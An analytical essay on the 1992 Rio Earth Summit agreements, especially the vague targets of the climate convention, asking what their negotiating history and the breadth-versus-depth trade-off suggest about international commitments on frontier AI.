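# Whether the vague 1992 Rio agreements predict how far international frontier-AI commitments can go

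## What did the 1992 Rio agreements settle, and what did they leave open?

The Earth Summit, formally the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development, met in Rio de Janeiro from 3 to 14 June 1992. By the UN's count, 179 countries took part. The summit's five main texts dealt with how to reconcile economic development with environmental protection. The best known is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (the climate convention), which became the basis for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement. Nearly every state has joined the convention, but it sets no binding limit on any country's emissions.

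Governments and companies have made mostly voluntary international commitments on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The 1992 climate treaty may therefore be a guide to how far such commitments can go, since almost every country joined it and it required no particular cut in emissions. Whether it is depends on which parts of the Rio texts were vague, because some were specific.

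### The five texts and their legal force

Two of the five agreements are treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. The climate convention commits its members, called Parties, to address their greenhouse gas emissions and report on their actions. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 1. Objectives* lists three aims, without numerical targets or deadlines: conserving biological diversity, using it sustainably and sharing the benefits of genetic resources fairly. More than 150 countries signed each treaty at the summit, according to *Products of the 1992 Earth Summit* (Sessions, 1993).

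The other three texts create no treaty obligations. The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) consists of 27 principles on how states should behave. Sands and Galizzi (2012), in *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, 16 June 1992*, point out that some of them nevertheless restate customary law, meaning rules that already bind states through general practice. Agenda 21 is a voluntary action plan, hundreds of pages long, for everyone from local councils to UN agencies. The forest principles began as talks on a binding forest convention and ended as a text that the United Nations (1992) published with the words "non-legally binding" at the head of its title. (A treaty on desertification, which people often count as the third Rio convention, came later and grew out of Agenda 21.)

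Legal force is separate from precision. Principle 18 of the Rio Declaration gives states a fairly exact instruction to notify other states immediately of emergencies likely to cause them sudden environmental harm, but the Declaration is not a treaty. Article 4.1 of the climate convention is binding and requires every Party to draw up and carry out a national programme against climate change, but each Party may take its own priorities and circumstances into account. *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* (Depledge, 2019) describes this as leaving Parties considerable latitude over how much to do. A government could therefore comply with a modest programme.

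### Three kinds of detail

An agreement can settle or leave open at least six things: the goal, the deadline, who must do what, how to measure it, who checks, and what happens after a breach. Some of these are often settled or left open together, so it helps to name the groups.

A *concrete goal* is a measurable quantity that the parties must reach by a stated date. "Halve sulphur emissions by 2005" qualifies, but "protect the atmosphere" does not, nor does "halve sulphur emissions" without a date. *Operational detail* specifies what each party must do, how that is measured, who inspects it, and what happens if the party fails. *Procedural detail* consists of fixed rules for meeting, reporting and reviewing. An agreement can have a lot of procedural detail even if nobody could tell whether its goal had been reached.

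Reporting has features of both operational and procedural detail, but it makes more sense to treat it as procedural. A duty to file an emissions inventory names an actor and a task, as an operational duty would, yet a state can fully meet it while its emissions rise every year.

### A goal without a number

Article 2 of the climate convention opened for signature at Rio (United Nations, 1992) sets the objective of stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". The article does not specify a concentration, a temperature or a year. It gives only a time-frame "sufficient" for ecosystems to adapt naturally, for food production to continue without threat and for economic development to proceed sustainably.

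One reason for this, Depledge explains, is that researchers in the early 1990s could not yet say which impacts went with which greenhouse gas concentrations. Another is that how much danger is too much is a political judgement, which better science would not have settled. Governments did not agree on a temperature limit until 2010.

Even if Article 2 had named a target greenhouse gas concentration, governments would still have had to divide the work of reaching it, because no single state controls the concentration in the atmosphere. The objective contains no formula for dividing that work.

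The convention comes closest to a concrete goal in Article 4.2, which covers the industrialised countries listed in Annex I. These are the members of the OECD, a group of richer market economies, and former communist states then moving to market economies. One subparagraph mentions a return to "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the decade. The next has these countries report on their policies "with the aim of returning" to 1990 levels. The date and the baseline are therefore in different subparagraphs, and the return to 1990 levels is only an aim. *Global Climate Change Governance*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), describes this as a requirement to reduce emissions. The wording does not support that, and Depledge reports broad agreement that the provision amounts to a "soft" or "quasi" target. It came out of hard bargaining, above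 all with the United States.

Taken element by element, the substance of the treaty looks like this.

| Element | What the climate convention fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stable greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that avoids danger | The level |
| Deadline | A non-binding aim for industrialised countries, by 2000 | Any date for the overall objective |
| Who must do what | National programmes from all Parties; policies to limit emissions from industrialised countries; funding from the richer ones | The size of each country's cut or payment |
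| Measurement | National emission inventories, using comparable methods | The methods themselves, which Parties had to agree later |
| Checking | Collective review of national reports | Any power to inspect a country |
| Consequences | Negotiation, then conciliation, if Parties fall into dispute | Any penalty for missing the aim |

The dispute procedure in the last row is weaker than it may look. A conciliation commission can only make recommendations. A state can accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice or of an arbitration panel, but by 2019 only three Parties had made any declaration on the matter, and no Party had ever used the procedure.

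### A calendar with dates in it

The convention's procedural rules are much more precise. The convention was to enter into force ninety days after the fiftieth ratification, and did so on 21 March 1994. The Conference of the Parties, its supreme decision-making body, had to meet within a year of that date and every year afterwards unless it decided otherwise. The convention also set up a secretariat and two standing committees, one for scientific advice and one for implementation.

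Industrialised countries also had to submit their first reports within six months of the convention taking effect for them. Developing countries had three years from that point or from when funding arrived, and the least developed could choose their own time. An industrialised country's report had to describe its policies in detail and give a specific estimate of their effect on its emissions, and the secretariat had to make the report public. These requirements matter for judging how vague the treaty was, because a government that had promised no particular cut still had to publish a projection that anyone could compare with the 1990 level.

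The convention also settled how funding would be channelled but not how much there would be. It defines a financial mechanism and entrusts it, for an interim period, to the Global Environment Facility, an existing international fund. The richer countries must provide "new and additional" resources to pay developing countries' full reporting costs. They must also meet the "agreed full incremental costs" of other measures, such as the extra cost of building a wind farm instead of a cheaper coal plant. Depledge traces that phrase to a compromise between developing countries, which wanted "full", and donors, which wanted "agreed" because they feared an open-ended commitment. The text includes both words but no sum. Since another clause makes developing countries' performance depend on how well the richer ones deliver money and technology, the missing sum left a large part of everyone's obligations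 undetermined.

The most important procedure was a review of whether the industrialised countries' commitments were adequate. Article 4.2(d) required the Conference of the Parties to carry out this review at its first session and take "appropriate action", then to hold a second review by the end of 1998. The review was more than a formality, because governments already knew when they adopted the convention that its commitments would not be enough, as Boisson de Chazournes records in *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*.

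The climate convention is a *framework convention*, which sets an objective, principles and institutions and leaves specific duties to later agreements. A later treaty that adds such duties is called a *protocol*. Under Article 17, only Parties to the convention may join one of its protocols, and only the states that join a protocol take decisions under it. A government can therefore stay in the convention and refuse the protocol. If more exact duties drive states away, the loss may be visible only in the protocol's membership.

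At first the Parties kept to the schedule. They met in Berlin in 1995, carried out the adequacy review and opened the negotiations that led to Kyoto. Other procedures stalled. The first session was supposed to adopt voting rules, but oil-exporting developing countries insisted on consensus for all decisions, and in 2019 the Parties still had not agreed on a rule for voting on matters of substance. Negotiators drafted a process for helping Parties that had trouble complying, then shelved it in 1998 because they could not agree on who would sit on the committee.

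The 1992 text had left both of those matters to later meetings, but procedure can also fail when the treaty itself spells it out. The treaty set a deadline for the second adequacy review, which never took place. Developing countries wanted the review to examine whether rich countries had done what they promised, while developed countries wanted it to examine whether the promises were large enough. Depledge found the item still on the provisional agenda two decades later, "in abeyance", which shows that a treaty deadline can put a question before governments every year without making them answer it.

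### The claim in four steps

The argument that Rio predicts the course of frontier-AI agreements has four steps.

1. Open goals brought near-universal signature.
2. Open goals also postponed the dispute over who would bear the costs.
3. Once governments added detail, participation or performance fell.
4. Commitments on frontier AI will follow the same course.

The convention had 165 signatories by June 1993, and the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* ratification record puts its present membership at 198 Parties. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026, which takes effect a year later (United Nations, 2026). It is less clear whether open goals explain the broad membership. IISD holds that the lack of binding targets, along with deliberately ambiguous wording, helped the convention through adoption and entry into force. This is plausible because the treaty forbids reservations,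 the declarations by which a state joins a treaty but exempts itself from a particular clause. A binding target that a large emitter could not accept might therefore have kept that emitter out altogether. But the convention also offered poorer countries money and technology, and they may have signed for that.

The evidence for postponement is stronger, and some of it is in the treaty's text, which specifies which countries must pay but not how much. *Earth Summit*, a 2012 retrospective in Scientific American that first appeared in *Nature*, recounts that talks on both conventions had faltered before the summit because rich and poor countries disagreed over who should pay, but leaders signed anyway. It found that the core questions twenty years later were still "who must do what and who pays?"

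The third step combines two outcomes that a fair test has to count separately. *Participation* means which states or companies join a commitment and what share of the problem they account for. *Performance* means whether those that join do what they promised. A protocol might lose its largest emitter while every remaining member meets its target, or keep every member while half of them miss their targets. The United States' refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol is evidence about participation, but it doesn't show how the countries inside the protocol behaved.

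The forecast about AI is an inference that no study appears to have tested directly. It applies a pattern from states bargaining over greenhouse gases to a field in which companies make some of the promises themselves. The choice of Rio text for comparison also matters. The climate convention was a binding treaty with annual meetings, compulsory reports and a scheduled review of its own adequacy. An AI declaration with open goals and none of those procedures would be more like the Rio Declaration, and the climate convention's later history would be a poor guide to what happens to such a declaration.

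## Why did almost every state sign the climate convention?

In December 1990 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a climate convention in time for the Rio summit. The committee first met outside Washington in February 1991 and adopted a text in New York on 9 May 1992. The convention opened for signature at the summit, and by the last day, 14 June, 154 states and the European Community had signed. The United Nations counted 165 signatories when the signing period closed on 19 June 1993.

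The lack of a binding target may not fully explain these numbers, because many governments had wanted a target, and most signatories would have been exempt from it in every version of the text.

### A framework or a target

The negotiators had a recent model in the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states only to cooperate in protecting the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 then set a timetable for cutting the chemicals that damage it. The United States wanted a climate treaty like the Vienna Convention, while European states wanted one like the Montreal Protocol, according to *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995), a history by Hecht and Tirpak, two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency.

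In Sprinz and Luterbacher's *International Relations and Global Climate Change* (1996), the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky gives a fuller account of governments' positions. Nearly all governments accepted the basic elements of a framework convention, although the oil producers would have preferred no convention. Governments disagreed about what to add. The European Community and the Alliance of Small Island States, a group of countries threatened by rising seas, wanted "targets and timetables" for industrialised countries. The United States and the oil producers opposed them. Most other developing countries supported them as long as the targets applied only to the industrialised world.

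States divided differently over institutions. The United States, the main opponent of a numerical target, joined other OECD countries in wanting regular meetings, detailed reporting and a procedure for dealing with non-compliance, while developing countries feared that strong institutions would infringe their sovereignty. The US position helps to explain why the treaty set a firm schedule for meetings and reports despite its loose goal.

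In June 1991 Japan proposed a middle course called "pledge and review", with support from Britain and France. Each country would announce what it intended to do about its emissions, and an international team would review the pledges periodically. Environmental groups called this "hedge and retreat", and the developing countries' bloc, the Group of 77, declared it dead in that form. Robert Reinstein, the chief US negotiator, later said he had encouraged others to introduce the idea so that he could return to it at the end of the talks. He and his State Department colleague Stephanie Kinney described the negotiations in 2010 to ADST, an American oral-history archive for diplomats.

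### Why Washington refused a number

Three of President George H. W. Bush's senior advisers had the most influence on the American position: his chief of staff, his budget director and the chairman of his Council of Economic Advisers. According to Hecht and Tirpak, they doubted that the science justified the expense and worried about what the United States might have to pay developing countries. They also had no agreed estimate of the cost at home. The Council estimated that moving to cleaner energy would cost between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100, but a congressional research office argued in February 1991 that the country could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 30 per cent within 25 years at minimal cost.

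Reinstein saw the treaty as an energy agreement. Coal generated about 60 per cent of American electricity, and he told ADST that a cap on fossil fuels would indirectly cap economic growth. Ratification would also take 67 votes in the Senate. Going through the states alphabetically, he counted 34 senators likely to oppose it well before the end of the list and concluded that no treaty with a target could pass. He made this count in his head and described it eighteen years later, so it is better evidence of his reasoning than of how the Senate would have voted.

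Some European governments could promise emissions cuts more cheaply. Germany was closing inefficient East German plants after reunification, and Britain was switching from coal to North Sea gas. But Bodansky doubts that cost fully explains the split, because stabilising emissions would have been easier for the United States than for Norway or Japan. He also points to domestic politics. In Washington, the economic and energy departments had taken the issue away from the head of the EPA, who reportedly favoured targets. In Germany, Canada and the Netherlands, the environment and foreign ministries kept control much longer.

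The United States objected to being legally responsible for meeting the target, even though it was likely to come close. In April 1992 the administration published an analysis showing that existing programmes could bring US emissions in 2000 to within 1.5 to 6 per cent of stabilisation. Other governments assumed that Washington would now accept the target, but the White House still refused. It feared that population growth, fuel prices or a strong economy would push emissions towards the top of the projected range, and that a binding promise would then force it to adopt expensive policies.

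Countries' public positions may also have overstated the support for a binding target. Kinney recalled that Norway could back targets in front of its European neighbours because it knew the Americans would block them. At a meeting in Paris that April, Reinstein told the other rich countries that most of them could not meet the target either, and offered to explain why, country by country. By his own account, nobody accepted. He was not a neutral witness, but Bodansky also notes that the gap between the United States and other OECD countries narrowed in 1991 and 1992, as their economics and energy ministries began to see what a target would involve.

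### The bargain before the final session

The committee worked by consensus, so a large country could hold up the whole text. The June summit was a hard deadline, and Bush would not say whether he would attend until he had a climate agreement he liked. Hecht and Tirpak call his attendance "a key negotiating point". The United States did give way on money. It had previously refused to accept that developing countries needed funds to take part, but in February 1992 it offered $50 million to the Global Environment Facility and another $25 million for studies in those countries.

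The compromise on emissions came from Britain and the United States. After the Paris talks failed, the British negotiator David Fisk asked Reinstein what he needed. Fisk then suggested putting the commitment to address emissions in one paragraph and the idea of returning them to an earlier level in another. Reinstein told ADST that he wrote most of the text, but Hecht and Tirpak say British negotiators drafted it at the State Department. In both accounts, the two governments settled the wording before the last session opened in New York on 30 April.

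Bush then telephoned the leaders of Britain, France and Germany. According to Reinstein, Bush warned Chancellor Helmut Kohl that he would not go to Rio if German officials spoiled the text. The committee's French chairman put the wording into his draft.

One word was still in dispute. The Anglo-American text described the return to earlier levels as a "guideline", and the Germans asked for "aim" or "goal", both of which had already appeared in the negotiations. Most of Bush's cabinet was reluctant to change anything. The treaty says "aim" partly because the energy secretary, James Watkins, could accept it. He thought that "goal" sounded like a target, but that "aim" allowed for failure, because people who aim at a target sometimes miss.

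*Negotiators OK Treaty to Curb Global Warming* (*Los Angeles Times*, 1992) reported that negotiators from 143 countries approved the convention on 9 May without a vote. It said the other delegations gave in to the United States because they thought a treaty without it would be worthless. Reinstein remembers the chairman bringing down the gavel while the Kuwaiti delegation was still waving its sign to ask for the floor. Adoption by consensus is therefore poor evidence that every government was content, and signatures are a better measure.

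### Article 4.2, phrase by phrase

Article 4.2 could easily have been written as a plain duty for each industrialised country to return its emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. It contains all the parts of that duty, but in different places. The table follows the wording in the United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee for a Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992).

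| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| (a) Each industrialised Party "shall adopt national policies and take corresponding measures" | A binding duty to have a policy |
| (a) "by limiting" its emissions | A direction but no amount; a country could argue that slower growth in emissions counts |
| (a) The policies "will demonstrate" that developed countries are taking the lead | A description of what the policies will show, with "will" in place of the "shall" used for duties |
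| (a) "recognizing that the return by the end of the present decade to earlier levels" would help | The date, but no baseline year; the Parties share a belief and promise nothing |
| (a) "taking into account" different starting points, economic growth, available technologies and "other individual circumstances" | Grounds on which any country can justify doing less |
| (b) Each of these Parties "shall communicate" its policies and its projected emissions for the period in (a) | A binding duty to report, with a forecast up to 2000 |
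| (b) "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels" | The baseline, but no date of its own; countries may pool their efforts, and returning is only an aim |

To combine the date and the baseline into one obligation, one has to argue that "the period" in (b), which governs the forecasts, also sets the deadline for the aim. That is a reasonable reading of what the negotiators intended, but it is not a clear legal duty, and Bodansky considers its legal status uncertain.

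The list of circumstances in (a) grew as more people asked for protection. Reinstein says that the US budget director wanted economic growth included, and that New Zealand, where most emissions were methane from sheep, asked for available technology to be added.

The treaty required industrialised countries to adopt policies and file reports, but limiting emissions was only an aim, so a country whose emissions rose throughout the 1990s would not have broken the treaty by missing it.

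### What had the United States agreed to?

Governments began arguing about this wording before most leaders had signed. The Bush administration announced that it had secured an agreement without legally binding targets or deadlines. European officials left New York saying that the United States had made a legally binding commitment to take measures *aimed* at stabilising its emissions. The two statements are compatible, because Article 4.2 obliges industrialised countries to take measures but not to reach a particular emissions level. The Europeans went beyond the text only when they suggested that the United States had to take some specific action, which the article does not prescribe.

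In the first days of the summit, about a dozen European countries tried to settle the matter with a joint declaration giving their interpretation of the American obligation. *Bid to Press U.S. for Air Pollution Limits Is Failing* (1992), in the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that by Saturday 6 June only Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands were still keen. US officials had discouraged the idea, reportedly hinting that it would not help relations with the countries behind it. Supporters had also realised that the declaration could weaken their claim that the treaty contained a target of stabilising emissions by 2000. If they declared themselves bound by that target, Washington could reply that they had taken on an extra commitment of their own, beyond what the treaty required.

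Bush signed the convention on 12 June. In his *Statement on Signing the Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), he said the treaty required countries to formulate, implement and publish national programmes, but did not mention returning emissions to 1990 levels. He also invited the other industrialised countries to present their plans for review by 1 January. A coal lobbyist at the summit told reporters that the president was "calling their bluff".

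Outsiders also had trouble with the text. In May the *Los Angeles Times* reported that governments had no time limit for cutting emissions. Five weeks later, its article *Earth Summit Ends on Note of Hope, Not Achievement* (1992) described an aim of stabilising them at 1990 levels by 2000. Hecht and Tirpak, who worked for one of the governments concerned, wrote that the immediate goal was to return *global* emissions to 1990 levels, although Article 4.2 covers only industrialised countries.

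The climate convention does not fit very well with the suspicion that vague agreements work by misleading each party into believing it has won. Only 17 countries had signed by 6 June, and by then the American interpretation was public and the Europeans had already protested against it. The governments that signed over the following week could easily have known that Washington did not consider itself bound to any level of emissions.

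### Who needed the open wording?

One sceptical explanation is that nearly every state signed because the convention contained little to object to. LibreTexts' *A Brief History of Climate Diplomacy* takes roughly this view, describing a treaty with "little real content". Signing also committed states to little, since a treaty does not bind a state until it ratifies. But states ratified fairly quickly too. The United States did so in October 1992, the first large industrialised country to ratify, and the fiftieth ratification came in December 1993.

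A weakness of this explanation is that the missing target directly affected only a minority of the signatories. Article 4.2 covers about three dozen industrialised countries, and the European proposal would have covered the same group. The choice between a firm target and a soft one made no difference to the emissions of well over a hundred of the 154 states that signed at Rio. If anything, the small island states and most of the Group of 77 would have preferred the firm target.

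The convention's open wording does explain why the United States signed. The United States had rejected binding targets throughout, its president had made his attendance conditional on the text, and it signed after getting the wording it wanted. A few other states, such as Japan and Norway, may also have been relieved. A treaty with 150 signatories looks almost universal with or without one more, but the United States was the biggest emitter of carbon dioxide, so the open wording greatly increased the share of the world's emissions that the signatories accounted for.

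Developing countries had other reasons to sign. Their duties were lighter, and richer countries had to pay for their reports. During the talks, India had proposed balancing developing countries' commitments with financial support, and the final text reflected this. A poor country therefore risked little by joining and could hope for money and technology. Bodansky lists lighter duties and financial incentives among the ways environmental treaties attract members.

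Developing countries could not count on much money, though. The American offer of $75 million was small for a global programme, and Singapore's Tommy Koh, one of the summit's leading negotiators, said that governments had mostly put off decisions on aid until the autumn. Reinstein summarised the finance article as "we agreed to pay what we agreed to pay". Here, too, open wording suited the countries that would have had to pay. Developing countries wanted a firm guarantee of funds and signed without one, so the vagueness about money is more likely to have kept donors in than to have attracted recipients.

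Opinions differ on the role of science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, issued its first report in 1990. In her United Nations introduction to the treaty, Boisson de Chazournes holds that the report contributed a lot to the success of the negotiations, but Bodansky finds that the panel had no substantial effect on the negotiations themselves. The two views are easier to reconcile if the report influenced governments mainly before the negotiations began. It helped persuade them to open talks, and agreeing to negotiate was already a large step towards a treaty. It did not settle what the treaty should require, since Bush's senior advisers had the same report and remained unconvinced.

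The summit had a clearer effect on the number of signatures, which rose from 17 on 6 June to more than 100 by the evening of the 13th and 155 on the 14th, including the European Community's. Only ten more followed over the next twelve months. Heads of government had come to Rio to sign something in front of the world's press, and most would have found it awkward to go home without doing so. Some would no doubt have signed later anyway, so the surge is better evidence that the summit sped up signing than that it raised the final total.

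The deadline also affected the wording. Sprinz and Luterbacher include Bodansky's judgement that serious bargaining began only in the last months, once governments realised they would have to compromise to have a convention ready for Rio. They had little time left and had to decide by consensus, so they could not resolve their differences over targets, finance and non-compliance. Instead, they wrote ambiguous clauses or left the matter to later meetings. The pressure that led many states to sign was therefore also partly responsible for the vague wording. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the deadline on signatures from that of the vague wording, because a summit with no deadline might have produced both a more exact text and fewer signatures.

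Many governments that wanted a target accepted a treaty without one because they saw it as a first step. Kohl used the summit to invite the signatories to Germany the following year to start drafting protocols. Richard Mott, a lawyer for the World Wildlife Fund, pointed out that the treaty's objective of protecting ecosystems could be used to demand much deeper cuts. Three months before Rio, Chayes, Skolnikoff and Victor had argued in *A Prompt Start* (1992) that reporting and review could build agreement on norms even without binding commitments. They also wanted preparations for protocols to begin at once.

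Reinstein, the chief American negotiator, says he added a phrase to the adequacy review so that it would continue until the treaty's objective was met. He knew that industrialised countries could not stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations by themselves, so the review would eventually have to turn to China, India and Brazil. He expected later meetings to draw in these large developing countries, while Europeans expected them to bind the United States. Both sides could sign because the treaty provided for those meetings. Neither would have had that reason to sign an agreement with equally open goals but no fixed calendar.

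### The treaty Washington refused

The United States refused to sign the Convention on Biological Diversity, even though the convention's goals were as vague as the climate treaty's and about as many states signed it at the summit. This is evidence that vague goals alone are not enough to persuade a state to sign.

The *Los Angeles Times* reported at the end of the summit that the objections to the biodiversity treaty came largely from the American biotechnology industry. The treaty treated genetic engineering as potentially unsafe, and the administration thought it failed to protect patents. It also included the principle that poor countries should share in the profits from products companies developed from their plants and other organisms. These objections concerned clauses that affected a leading American industry, not the treaty's overall goals, so a government could raise them and still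 support conserving species.

Vague wording may even have made the patent problem worse, because companies that depend on patents want a firm guarantee that their rights will survive, which an ambiguous clause cannot give. Ambiguity had protected American firms from a possible new duty in the climate talks, but in the biodiversity treaty it left them unsure about rights they already had. This is an inference from the administration's stated complaint, but it suggests that the appeal of vague wording to a government depends on what is left vague.

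The same president decided within a fortnight to sign the climate convention and not to sign the biodiversity convention, so a change of administration or the mood of the summit cannot explain the different outcomes. One difference was that the United States had helped to rewrite the clause it objected to in the climate convention, Article 4.2, before the convention was adopted. William Reilly, the head of the EPA and leader of the US delegation, tried something similar for biodiversity during the summit, sending the White House a confidential memo with changes that would have allowed the United States to sign. The White House turned him down, and someone leaked the memo to the press.

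## Why would vague wording widen agreement, and what does it cost?

Vague wording lets governments that disagree on a figure sign the same treaty without changing their positions. Suppose one government will cut its emissions by at most 10 per cent and another will not sign anything below 30 per cent. No figure satisfies both, but both can promise "substantial" cuts, and each can define the word for its own parliament.

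The 2011 climate talks in Durban are a well-documented case. The European Union would extend its commitments under the Kyoto Protocol only if all countries agreed to work towards a new, legally binding treaty, but India refused to promise one. In the final hours the two settled on "an agreed outcome with legal force", which was added to the text as a third option after "a protocol" and "another legal instrument". Those two terms had established meanings, but according to Moncel's *Unconstructive Ambiguity in the Durban Climate Deal of COP 17 / CMP 7*, the new phrase had no established meaning in climate law. India's environment minister then told parliament that India could not yet accept a binding agreement to cut emissions and that the decision left the legal form open, while the EU's climate commissioner called the conference a breakthrough.

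This technique is known as *constructive ambiguity*, which Park and Konken (2022), in *Exploiting Treaty Ambiguity*, describe as defining treaty terms with deliberately ambiguous words. Its defenders argue that international arrangements grow by small steps, and that an ambiguous text keeps all parties negotiating toward the next one. Moncel accepts that this can happen but objects to the delay, because the new agreement would not take effect until 2020, and by then governments might have missed their chance to limit warming to two degrees. Negotiators adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 as planned, but emissions in the meantime added to the problem. Even ambiguity that leads to a treaty can therefore do harm if the problem gets worse while governments wait.

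### Uncertainty, conflict and avoidance

Negotiators may leave a clause vague because they don't know what it should require. This is partly why the climate convention named no safe concentration of greenhouse gases. National lawmakers do the same. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) contrasts a rule such as "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" with a standard such as "do not drive recklessly". With a rule, lawmakers decide in advance what is unacceptable, but with a standard they leave a court to decide once it knows the facts. The drafters of the European Economic Community's competition law used both, banning price-fixing by name and also banning, in general terms, agreements that distort competition, because they could not foresee every other abuse.

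Vagueness can also come from unresolved conflict, when the parties know what they want but want different things. The vagueness at Durban was mostly of this kind. The title of Klabbers (2025), *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, fits such clauses well.

A government may also understand a duty, and even expect to fulfil it, but not want to be held accountable if it fails. The Bush administration's position in 1992 was close to this, since its own figures put the United States within a few per cent of the target it refused. Abbott and colleagues cite advice in the State Department's treaty manual that very general undertakings, with no criteria for performance, often reflect an intention not to be legally bound.

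Whether negotiators later agree on specific wording depends on which of these reasons led them to leave it vague. If they were only uncertain, better research should let them add the missing detail. Research will not settle a conflict over who pays, which takes a bargain or a change of government. A government that wants to avoid a duty will probably resist detail even when the science is clear and the cost is low. These reasons overlap, and a government that is avoiding a duty has a strong incentive to call it scientific caution. Its actions after the uncertainty has shrunk are therefore better evidence of its motives than its earlier statements.

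### Ten states and one number

A simple example shows what a treaty gains and loses by requiring more of its members. Ten states of equal size share a problem. The least willing state will accept a burden of 1 to deal with it, the next a burden of 2, and so on up to 10. The treaty sets one duty, *d*, for every member, and a state joins if the burden of that duty is no more than it will accept.

If the duty is 1, all ten states join. If it is 4, the three states that would accept at most 1, 2 or 3 stay out, and seven join. With a duty of *d*, 11 − *d* states join and each contributes *d*, so their total effort is *d*(11 − *d*).

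| Duty on each member (*d*) | States that join | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

In this example, participation is the number of members, and *d* is the treaty's *depth*, meaning how much a commitment requires beyond what its parties would have done anyway. Raising the depth by one unit gains one unit from each of the 10 − *d* states that stay, and loses the *d* units that the departing state contributed. The treaty's total effect therefore rises until the depth reaches 5, stays the same at 6, and then falls. The treaty that achieves the most has five or six members. A treaty with all ten achieves no more than one that binds only the most willing state.

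If a promise to take "appropriate measures" replaces the number, all ten states sign, but each does what it would have done without a treaty, so the extra effort is zero. Anyone counting signatures would rank this text above the treaty that does three times as much as the shallowest one.

The example depends on four assumptions: the states are equally large, every member does what it promised, all members have the same duty, and a vague text has no effect on anyone's behaviour, then or later. Much of the scholarly debate about breadth and depth is over whether assumptions like these hold.

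### A precise promise can be an easy one

An agreement's precision is separate from its depth, or how demanding its rules are, though the example treats a vague text as one that requires nothing. Abbott and colleagues describe agreements along three dimensions. *Obligation* is how far the parties are legally bound, *precision* is how clearly the rules define the required conduct, and *delegation* is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rules. Depth is separate from all three. They warn that a choice between high and low is crude, but rate several agreements connected with Rio and its ozone precedents as follows.

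| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on ozone (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21 (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Forest principles (1992) | Low | High | Low |

The climate convention's provisions on emissions can be grouped with the Vienna Convention, which governments made legally binding by giving up detail. In the forest principles, they kept the detail and gave up legal force.

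A precise rule can constrain people less than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. If they take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed, they slow to 40, but a speed limit of 55 would not slow them at all. The interim agreement from the first US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks contained a similarly precise but undemanding rule. It froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those already under construction.

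Vague rules also do less harm where someone has the authority to interpret them. European competition law became detailed because courts and officials kept applying its broad ban to particular cases. Most international agreements have no such body, so the states bound by a vague rule usually decide for themselves what it means. Members of the climate convention were in this position because its dispute procedure went unused. Grandits (2023), in *Discretion in International Environmental Law*, also sees a drawback in leaving states discretion, but sees a benefit too, partly because environmental problems often need flexible responses.

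Agreements can differ in so many ways that a single choice between depth and participation may misdescribe the problem. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call that view "too simple and probably misleading". They treat an agreement's specificity as one of several aspects of its depth.

### High compliance with undemanding treaties

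In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, observed that states mostly keep their treaty commitments, even though hardly anyone punishes them for failing. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous texts, a lack of administrative capacity or changed circumstances. They favoured clearer procedures, technical help and openness about what each state was doing. If they were right, governments could make agreements much more demanding without adding penalties.

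Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that states choose which treaties to sign, and tend to choose ones they can easily keep. They compare this to a school board member who finds that orchestras make few mistakes even after a 75 per cent cut in rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, a high compliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the treaty required states to change their behaviour.

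In their illustrative model, two states each start with a tariff of 100 per cent. Each would gain if both cut their tariffs, but would gain more in the short run by cheating. To deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, each state need only threaten to suspend the deal for two periods. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating, so larger cuts require the threat of longer suspensions. Under the model's assumptions, even the threat of ending cooperation for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. That figure is specific to the model, but the reasoning applies to any agreement in which members profit by breaking their promises while others keep theirs.

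The Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution agreement, is their clearest example of consensus reached by sacrificing content. Its negotiators won general support by removing any meaningful limits on dumping and providing no enforcement for the limits that remained. Pollution then increased. The rules for oil tankers are a more encouraging case. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect.

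Downs and colleagues credit the penalty for that improvement, because port authorities could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. But the new rule was also much easier to check, since an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks. The easier inspection and the stiffer penalty came together, so the case does not show how much either would have done alone.

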